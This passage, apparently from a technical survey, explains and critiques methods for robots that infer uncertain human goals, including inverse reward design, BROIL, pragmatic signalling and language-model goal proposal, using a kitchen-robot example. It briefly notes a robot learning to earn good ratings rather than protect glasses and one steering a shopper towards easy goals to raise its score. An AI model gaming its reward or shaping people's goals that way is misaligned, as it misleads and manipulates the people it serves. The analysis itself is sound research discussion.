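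1. It works out how it would behave in the environment she had in mind if it maximised the reward she wrote. Call the average feature counts of that behaviour φ̃.
2. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour was good by her true weights, w. The probability of her stated reward is then proportional to exp(β · w · φ̃).
3. It applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior over the true weights:

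P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

4. It draws a sample of weights from this posterior and picks the plan that does best under the least favourable weights in the sample.

This is the Boltzmann formula again, where the choices are the rewards she could have written. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all of them. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible stated reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, the robot runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations with the feature counts φ̃.

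The environment she had in mind contained no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she wrote. Her stated reward therefore provides no evidence about the weight on lava, which keeps its prior distribution. Suppose the robot thinks this weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and a shortcut across one square of lava would save 4 units of effort. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, as does one that follows the stated reward literally. The shortcut's worst case is 4 − 10 = −6, so the cautious robot goes round. Step 4 therefore departs from the standard assistance game, in which the robot maximises expected reward.

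In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava. In the simplest tests, the robot had either a separate feature for each kind of terrain or two sensors whose readings had always matched in training but differed on lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in both cases.

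In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The researchers valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three. The fitted reward gave lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that followed it literally could go into the lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised it were as likely as the stated one. Both robots did worse when the stated reward relied on a classifier to label the squares, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

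These results show that the method can handle a feature whose weight the designer forgot to consider. They provide less evidence about the mistakes human designers make, because the researchers set the stated rewards themselves, at random in the simplest tests and by hand in the harder ones.

### What the worst case is compared with

Adding a constant to one reward function doesn't change which plan is best under that function, but it can change which plan has the best worst case. The table uses Ruth's ten trips, with the rewards given earlier.

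| Plan | *Care* | *Speed* | Worst case | Worst case relative to single glasses | Worst case relative to trays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single glasses | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Trays | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Padded rack | 6 | 6 | 6 | −4 | −4 |

Which plan is the cautious choice depends on the reference point the robot uses to measure each plan. It is the rack if the reference point is zero, single glasses if it is carrying single glasses, and trays if it is carrying trays. A plan used as the reference point loses only if some other plan is better under every hypothesis.

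Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Using the starting position makes an unsure robot stay where it is. Using the average features of the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route, because a single sample of weights then has to penalise only one kind of terrain rather than every dangerous terrain at once.

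### Balancing the average against the bad cases

A pure worst case ignores how probable each hypothesis is. After a hundred single glasses in a row, a robot that follows the first worst-case column would still use the padded rack and give up 4 of the 10 units that Ruth almost certainly could have had. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose how cautious the robot should be. Their method, BROIL, picks the plan π that maximises

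λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

Here ψ(π, R) is how well the plan π does if R is the true reward. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst 1 − α of the probability, or the worst 5% when α = 0.95. At λ = 1 the robot maximises expected reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only those worst cases.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure of *care* and α is 0.9. *Speed* then makes up half of the worst tenth, so single glasses have a CVaR of 5, compared with 6 for the rack. Single glasses have an expected reward of 9.5, so the robot prefers them to the rack if λ is above about 0.22. If evidence raises the robot's confidence in *care* to 98%, the CVaR of single glasses rises to 8 and the robot prefers them at any λ, whereas their worst-case reward stays the same unless the evidence rules out *speed*.

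Brown and colleagues tested this on a factory deciding when to replace machine parts. Leaving an old machine alone was probably cheap but could be very expensive. With α = 0.99 and 2,000 sampled rewards, the plan for λ = 1 never replaced anything. The plan for λ = 0 sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of wear, and always in the fourth. Plans for intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the bad cases for a small loss in expected reward.

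In another test, a robot had seen one demonstration, which stayed on white squares, and had to decide whether to cross red ones. When ψ was the plan's reward, even the robot with λ = 0 took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might be penalized too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When ψ was the plan's reward minus the demonstrator's, that robot avoided red squares entirely. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), comparing its plan with the demonstrator's makes a robot imitate her where the weights are uncertain but still lets it outperform her where they are well known.

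### Rewards that caution doesn't cover

CVaR depends on the robot's posterior, so it doesn't protect Ruth from a robot that has become certain of a wrong reward. After 1,000 evenings, the ordinary quick-or-tidy robot gives "wants tidy" a probability of about 10^−44. Even the worst 1% of its probability is then almost entirely on "wants quick", so A looks free of risk. Brown and colleagues compared plans across samples from the robot's posterior, so their tests can't show how BROIL performs when the true reward is outside that posterior. They state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

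Pure worst-case planning doesn't have this weakness, because it gives every hypothesis in Θ the same power to rule out an action. But it ignores rewards outside Θ. Suppose the padded rack has squeaky wheels and Ruth wants quiet, so her true reward is 10 for single glasses and −5 for the rack. A robot that considers only *care* and *speed* picks the rack because it seems to guarantee 6. A robot wrongly certain of *care* would carry single glasses, so caution leaves Ruth 15 worse off.

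The guarantee extends only slightly beyond Θ. If the true reward is a weighted average of rewards in Θ, the plan earns at least its worst-case value over Θ. If the plan's true value differs by at most δ from its value under some reward in Θ, it earns at least that worst-case value minus δ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise don't expect their method to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example is a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. A linear reward over these three numbers probably couldn't represent what the designer wants.

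Extra features can bring more rewards into Θ, but they make a worst-case robot more cautious. Suppose a plan is worth 10 and involves k unfamiliar features, each with a weight that could be 1 or −1. Its worst case is 10 − k, so with more than ten such features the robot does nothing, even if the features are harmless. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

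### Reading a single action as a signal

In the block game described earlier, a person can't redirect a robot that gives the first shape a probability below 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a repair that keeps the prior and the list of goals but drops the assumption that the person acts as if she were alone.

Their robot first imagines a literal robot, which does make that assumption and responds with some noise. It then works out what a person would do if she anticipated the literal robot's response, and interprets the real person's action as coming from such a person. Suppose the prior on the first shape is 1/4, each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1. With a noise setting of β = 1 for the literal robot, the person's expected rewards are:

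| Her move | If she wants the first shape | If she wants the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She should therefore place her block at the side for the first shape and on top for the second. A block at the side, which was ambiguous before, now identifies the first shape. If she is perfectly rational, seeing that block raises the robot's probability for the first shape to 1 from any prior between 0 and 1.

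Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies if the person's best signals for different goals don't overlap and signalling loses no reward. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. The first condition fails whenever there are more goals than actions available to the person.

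The proof also relies on the person choosing almost perfectly. With the numbers in the table, a block placed at the side raises the probability of the first shape to only 0.40 if β = 1, to 0.55 if β = 2, and to 0.99 if β = 10. If the prior is 1%, the two moves are worth almost the same to someone who wants the second shape, and β must be about 270 before a block at the side makes the first shape more likely than not.

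The person must also know that she is signalling. Suppose a quarter of people want the first shape, everyone chooses perfectly, and someone acting alone picks at random between equally good moves. The table shows how often each robot completes the wrong shape.

| Robot | If people anticipate the robot | If people act as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 25% | 25% |
| The proposed robot | 0% | 37.5% |

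The last figure illustrates Milli and Dragan's warning about robots that wrongly expect to be taught. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true in this game in the sense that a person who learns the convention can get either shape from their robot, while no move would get her the first shape from the literal robot.

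The paper calls its robot corrigible for this reason, but the human can only choose among goals already in Θ, and both players must know the prior. If she wants a third shape, her move makes the robot certain that she wants one of the two shapes in Θ. The paper's calculations cover only this block game with simulated people, so it is unknown how readily real people would adopt the convention.

### Learning from the reward itself

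Ananthakrishnan and colleagues go further and give the robot no prior, no model of human choice and no list of goals. In each of T rounds, the person has some preference and acts, the robot sees her action and responds, and both then see the reward. The robot keeps a separate record for each of her possible actions and learns which response to that action has brought the most reward.

This would work in Ruth's kitchen even if the robot lacked the hypothesis "wants quiet". Suppose she points to A or B each evening, the robot picks one, and it then learns how happy she was with the result. If she is happy when it follows her and unhappy when it doesn't, it will learn to follow her, even if it doesn't know why she points to A on some evenings and B on others.

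The person's job in the paper's algorithm is harder than the robot's. She simulates a planner that uses her past preferences to choose strategies for both players, and then she plays her own part. The planner rarely changes these strategies, so the robot has time to learn its part by trial and error.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight:

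regret = α · (best total) − (actual total)

They prove that with α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and the pair eventually earns at least about 63% of the best possible total. If the two agree in advance on a code that lets the person announce a new strategy, regret grows only as T^(1/2).

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. A person with k signals can trigger at most k different responses, and choosing the k that together satisfy the most preferences is a known hard problem. The guarantee can also take many rounds to become informative. With two actions each and a constant factor of 1, the T^(3/4) bound allows the pair to earn nothing for more than 200 million rounds, though the algorithm may learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

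The robot avoids a misspecified Θ by observing the reward directly, which a robot in a standard assistance game can't do. In practice, it would probably have to rely on Ruth's ratings. If she discovers a cracked glass only after she has rated the evening, the robot learns to earn good ratings rather than to protect the glasses.

The theorem also assumes a finite set of preferences, a person who follows the algorithm, and a sequence of preferences that doesn't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the last condition matters: if an opponent can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games with three preferences and two human actions, the pair earns on average at least 1/6 of a unit less reward per round than the best fixed strategies would. Even without an opponent, Ruth's wishes may well change in response to what the robot did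 last week, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

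## Language models as an open-ended source of goal hypotheses

A person can teach a robot a missing feature only after noticing that it is missing, and Ruth may not have time to do either. A pretrained language model could suggest missing goals for her. Suppose the robot is tipping cutlery into the sink and Ruth says, "You'll wake the baby." The designer never thought of noise, but a language model can infer from her remark that she probably wants quiet. The robot can then add "wants quiet" to Θ, in ordinary words, while it is still clearing up.

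### Goals that appear and change

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, adapt the assistance game to goals of this kind. In an open-universe assistance game, the person has an unknown number of goals instead of one fixed θ, and these goals can change at every step. The idea comes from an older planning model in which a robot doesn't know how many objects exist. The state at time t is

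(sₜ, {θₜ¹, θₜ², …})

where sₜ describes the environment and each θ is one current goal. The rule for how the environment changes also covers how the goals change. The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies. The shopper who wanted cake ingredients, for example, ends up with two goals, a vanilla cake for twelve and no dairy. Once an item is in her cart, it stops being a goal.

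Counting goals treats them all as equally important. Suppose the shopper wants vanilla, enough cake for twelve, a low price and no dairy. A cart that meets the first three goals scores 3, while a dairy-free cart that meets only one other goal scores 2. If she is allergic to dairy, she would rather have the second cart. The game also allows the robot's actions to influence her goals, so a robot that planned far ahead could score higher by steering her towards many easy goals.

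### How GOOD manages its list

Ma and colleagues' method for these games is GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue". In each round:

1. The robot acts or asks the person a question.
2. A language model receives the conversation and the current candidates, and proposes a few new ones. Each candidate is a list of up to eight goals, which can be vague or specific.
3. The robot removes candidates that have become unlikely, irrelevant or unsafe.
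4. A language model ranks the remaining candidates, and the robot plans its next actions around those that rank high enough.

A placeholder for "something else" always stays on the list.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, first ranked the proposed goals using Bayes' rule. In that version, a language model plays a character with each goal in turn, and the robot calculates how likely each character would be to say what the person actually said. The model also plays a character with no stated goal. If this character is the most likely to have said the person's words, the robot asks for new proposals.

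Suppose a robot that considers only *care* and *speed* hears Ruth's remark about the baby, and the three characters start with equal probability:

| Character | Probability of Ruth's words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Wants care | 10^−9 | 9% |
| Wants speed | 10^−10 | 0.9% |
| No stated goal | 10^−8 | 90% |

The third character wins, so the language model proposes more goals. If one of them is "wants quiet" and her words have a probability of 10^−6 under that goal, its posterior is about 99%.

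The character without a goal gives the robot a baseline for judging possible goals. Suppose the robot that considers only "wants quick" and "wants tidy" adds a character who picks A and B equally often. Ruth picks A on 55% of evenings, so this character has a divergence of 0.005, compared with 0.075 for "wants quick". The log-odds move towards the new character by 0.07 a day and average 3 after about six weeks, which is 95% confidence that neither goal fits. But if A were quieter on more than 62% of days, "wants quick" would predict her choices better than a coin toss. The robot would then have no reason to look for other goals, although it could still be picking the noisier way on more than a third of evenings.

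The Bayesian ranking needs the probability of every word the person says, which limited Ma and colleagues to open models such as Llama. They replaced it with a tournament that works with any language model. The robot samples 30% of the possible pairs of candidates and prompts the model to choose the candidate in each pair that better represents what the person wants. The chosen candidate gets 2 win points and the other gets 2 loss points. If the model rates both as equally likely, each gets 1 win point, and if it rates both as equally unlikely, each gets 1 loss point.

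The robot then describes each candidate's true win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. With a = win points + 1 and b = loss points + 1,

mean = a / (a + b), variance = ab / [(a + b)² · (a + b + 1)]

By default, the robot acts on a candidate if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02.

| Results so far | a | b | Mean | Variance | Does the robot act on it? |
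|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wins | 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.020 | No |
| 3 wins | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 8 wins and 1 loss | 17 | 3 | 0.850 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 5 ties, both likely | 6 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.015 | Yes |

A candidate can have a high win rate and still probably be wrong. Suppose four rival goals have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. If the language model always picks the more probable of two goals, the first wins all three of its comparisons. The robot then acts on that goal, although that goal has a 70% chance of being wrong. Five ties are also enough for a candidate to qualify, as the last row of the table shows. This makes sense for goals that can all be true, such as vanilla and no dairy, but not for rivals such as *care* and *speed*. The variance also shrinks as comparisons accumulate, whether or not the language model's judgments about people are accurate.

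Ma and colleagues claim neither that GOOD is optimal nor that it converges. The case for it therefore depends on experiments.

### Shopping, household and coding tasks

The 2026 revision of the paper tests GOOD on four kinds of task. Ten simulated people want ingredients for cakes or dinners, ten give tasks to a household robot in a simulator, ten want Python functions and five want faults fixed in existing software. A small language model plays each person from a written profile, with instructions not to reveal its preferences too quickly. The revision compares GOOD with two agents that keep no list of goals, one that plans from the full conversation and one that plans from a summary of it.

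Language models judged the results. In every kind of task, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both competitors on task performance, though it cost slightly more per round. But Ma and colleagues tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each competitor, so some of the advantage may come from choosing the best of seven. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, which was almost inevitable because the judge was instructed to treat a lack of explicit goals as a failure.

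The human ratings are better evidence. Ma and colleagues asked online workers to rate some of the results from an older set of runs:

| Method | Shopping carts: people | Shopping carts: language model | Household actions: people | Household actions: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD with the tournament | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD with a single ranking prompt | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

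People preferred both newer versions of GOOD to the agent that used the full conversation, by 10 to 12 points for shopping and 18 to 20 for household tasks. In the 2024 experiments, human raters had shown no significant preference between GOOD and such an agent in either domain. The tournament seems to matter less, since people rated the two newer versions about equally.

Ma and colleagues justify their use of language models as judges with correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between the human and automated scores. Each correlation is calculated from only the three pairs of averages in the table. If the human and automated averages were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as 0.85 would still occur about a third of the time. People and the language model also disagreed about which version of GOOD held better conversations, both in shopping and in household tasks.

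The scoring rules have a more serious flaw. They give too little weight to forbidden items, even though the evaluation instructions correctly include them as a concern. One simulated shopper is allergic to nuts. Necessary ingredients count for 40% of her cart's score, useful ones 20%, extras 10% and the absence of forbidden items 30%. One forbidden item cuts the last part from 10 to 3, so an otherwise perfect cart with a bag of peanuts scores 7.9, which the rules round up to 8 out of 10. A cart full of nuts can still score 7.

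### Weighing goals by how people plan

GOOD's tournament relies on a language model's judgment. Inverse planning is a more explicit method that evaluates a goal by how sensible the person's actions would be if she had it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Tan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) combines inverse planning with open-ended goal proposals. A simple model of letter sequences generates the proposals, and the paper mentions large language models only as a possible source in future work.

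In their game, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and an observer has to guess the word. The blocks in one round can spell between 145 and 807 English words. If the stack reads "ink", the letter model may propose "pink". But suppose the player then puts a *t* on top of the *p*. Someone who wanted to spell "pink" would have to take the *t* off again, so the observer lowers the probability of that word. The calculation uses the Boltzmann formula, with the remaining distance to the goal as a penalty. Each proposed goal g gets the weight

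P(g) · P(actions | g) / Q(g)

where Q(g) is the probability that the letter model proposes g. Without this division, a goal would gain weight just because it comes to mind easily. Suppose "wants quick" and "wants quiet" are equally probable, but a proposer names the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. A hundred proposals contain about 20 copies of "wants quick" and 2 of "wants quiet". Dividing each copy by its proposal probability gives both goals a total of 100, so they start even. This is harder with a language model, which can phrase the same goal in countless ways, so the robot would have to add up the probabilities of all of them to find Q(g).

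The correction makes the weights right only on average over many robots. If one robot's proposals happen not to include "wants quiet", that robot gives it zero weight.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much the weighing helps. The table gives the average probability that the observer assigned to the right word, over a range of settings for how many candidates it kept:

| Proposer | Proposals alone | With inverse planning |
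|---|---|---|
| Completes the latest stack | 0.13–0.14 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Completes any stack | 0.07 | 0.12–0.16 |

Inverse planning helped most with the weaker proposer, but the better proposer still led to better guesses. The combined model's guesses were also slightly closer to those of 100 people than guesses from exact inference over every possible word or from proposals alone.

Other systems do use language models to propose hypotheses. *AutoToM* (2025) uses one to suggest what a person may believe or want and to estimate the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) applies a related method to people choosing between restaurants and compares the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. This comparison can expose badly chosen weights, but it is possible only in situations simple enough for someone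 to work out the right answer.

Inverse planning needs a model of the environment, a list of the person's options and a value for β, and an error in any of these distorts the result in the ways already described. But a designer can inspect and change each assumption. A language model can interpret an ordinary remark such as Ruth's without this preparation, but it still relies on assumptions about people. Because nobody has written these down, it is much harder to find out which of them is wrong.

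In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested GOOD against their own method, BALI, in 967 simulated cooking sessions. Each simulated person prepared one of 30 recipes and gave two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". They say they used the earlier version of GOOD, which learns only from what the person says. In BALI, a language model proposes goals and scores them against the person's words and actions. The robot then favours actions that suit several likely goals, and asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption.

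| Method | Steps at which the top guess was right | Steps at which the right goal was in the top three | Unnecessary steps per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56% | 87% | 13.1 |
| GOOD | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 79% | 99% | 3.1 |

GOOD did about as well as the small language model on its own, so explicit Bayesian weighing added almost nothing here. Without questions, BALI's top guess was right about as often, but it wasted far fewer steps, probably because it also considered the second and third candidates. On average, two questions per session raised its accuracy more than any change in how it weighed goals. Ghose and colleagues also report that with questions, BALI made its last wrong guess within the first 7% of a session, which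 doesn't fit with its top guess being right at only 75% to 79% of steps.

An open list also has a disadvantage when the designer knows the possible goals. When Ghose and colleagues gave GOOD the complete list of recipes, its unnecessary steps fell from 13.4 to 5.0, although its top guess was right slightly less often.

### Goals that the model never proposes

Natural language can express almost any goal, but the robot can consider only the goals that the language model has proposed. A goal it has not proposed has zero probability, just as it would if the designer had left it out, although the model may still propose it later.

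If each proposal names the right goal with probability p, and the proposals are independent, the chance that n proposals all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.02, a set of 50 proposals misses the goal 36% of the time, and a set of 200 misses it 2% of the time. The robot needs about 150 proposals for a 95% chance of including the goal, or about 3,000 if the goal is more unusual, with p = 0.001.

Proposals from one language model are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same training and the same conversation. If one proposal rests on a misunderstanding of Ruth, later ones probably will too. The next table shows what happens if p averages 0.02 across households but varies between them.

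| Chance that one proposal names the goal | Missed after 50 proposals | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every household | 36% | 2% | Almost 0 |
| 3.5% in half of them, 0.5% in the rest | 47% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 4% in half of them, 0 in the rest | 56% | 50% | 50% |

For half of the households in the last row, the model never proposes the goal, no matter how many attempts it makes. The average success rate is 2% in every row, so it doesn't show this. To make proposals more varied, GOOD prompts the model with its existing candidates and requests different ones. This prevents repeats but adds no information about Ruth.

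Ma and colleagues ran a small test that separates proposing goals from ranking them, using the possible answers to 30 multiple-choice questions as the goals. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the tournament ranking method found it every time, while simpler ways of asking the language model found it between 56% and 63% of the time. When the model had to generate ten candidates itself, the right answer was no longer guaranteed to be among them, and the tournament lost its advantage. It succeeded 33% of the time, while the other methods, including an agent that answered the question directly, scored between 27% and 37%. The drop might be smaller or larger for a household robot, because the answers weren't anyone's real goals and the questions are harder without options.

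The proposals also depend on what the model has learned about people in general. Ma and colleagues argue that language models that plan from the whole conversation handle uncommon requirements poorly because their training data rarely contain them. GOOD's proposals also come from language models, so it probably has the same weakness.

The experiments can't easily reveal such gaps. One simulated shopper, for example, chooses her dinner by tarot cards. The scoring rules for her cart require root vegetables, leafy greens, honey, and herbs such as sage. A real person who shops by tarot might want something quite different. A robot that shares the assumptions behind these rules will score well whether or not it understands her.

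A single remark can help more than hundreds of proposals. Each proposal may have a 2% chance of being "wants quiet" before Ruth mentions the baby, and a chance close to 100% afterwards. Good questions can prompt such remarks, but a robot that chooses questions to distinguish between its current goals may never find the missing one. BALI, for example, measures its uncertainty over the goals it has already proposed. If these are *care* and *speed*, it has reason to ask which of the two Ruth wants. An open question, such as whether anything is bothering her, would give her a better chance to mention noise.

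Even when the language model proposes that Ruth wants quiet, a robot without a microphone can't tell which way of clearing up is quieter. The robot could query the model, but the model's answer would reflect that steel sinks are usually loud, not that Ruth has lined hers with rubber.

### Bad weights and early commitment

A goal on the list can still get the wrong weight. The role-play method multiplies the probabilities of all the words the person says, so small errors compound. Suppose the language model plays people in a hurry as slightly blunter than others, and Ruth is blunt whether or not she is in a hurry. If each of her words is 1.2 times as probable under "wants speed", a 20-word sentence gives a false ratio of about 38 to 1 in favor of that goal, and two such sentences give about 1,500 to 1. A robot that assumes too high a β becomes overconfident in the same way.

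Ma and colleagues tested the role-play method on multiple-choice questions in 2024. A language model with 8 billion parameters ranked a right answer first 94% of the time and one with 70 billion did so 88% of the time, so a larger model is not always more accurate. The test measured only how often the top answer was right, so it doesn't show whether goals given a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time.

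*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of a model ruling out too few goals and too many, in tasks where it is given a complete list of possible goals. In one case, the model gave every goal the same likelihood after seeing an action. This is reasonable if the action doesn't help distinguish between the goals, but otherwise the model has ignored evidence. In another, it narrowed 21 goals down to 8 and dropped the true one. The examples show that these errors happen, but not how often.

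A robot can also settle on a goal too early in a long conversation, a problem for which Ma and colleagues cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025). GOOD is partly protected because it looks for new candidates in every round. But each request for proposals includes the existing candidates and the whole conversation, so an early misunderstanding can influence later proposals. The robot also can't return to a goal it has removed unless the model proposes it again.

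Tan and colleagues created such situations in some rounds of their block game, where the first few moves suggested the wrong word. Both people and a version of the model that kept only two candidates tended to stay with their first guesses. Versions that kept more candidates mostly avoided this, because they considered more new words at every step.

Ghose and colleagues found that GOOD often guessed the right goal and then abandoned it, which is the opposite problem from committing too early. On average, it first guessed the right recipe 24% of the way through a session but made its last wrong guess 60% of the way through. The recipes took at most 31 steps, and the simulated people never changed their goals or made mistakes, so a long conversation with a real person could go differently.

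Some of a language model's guesses are easier for a robot to test. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes facts about a home, such as that there may be a plate in the fridge. The robot can check this by opening the fridge. But it translates the person's instruction into a formal goal at the start and doesn't treat that goal as uncertain, so it has no similar procedure for discovering that it was wrong about what the person wanted.

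A robot can't directly look up what Ruth wants, but she can read its list of possible goals. If the list contains only "wants care" and "wants speed", she can see that the baby is missing and correct the list without understanding probabilities. Ma and colleagues leave such corrections to future work, so their experiments don't show how often people would notice a missing goal.
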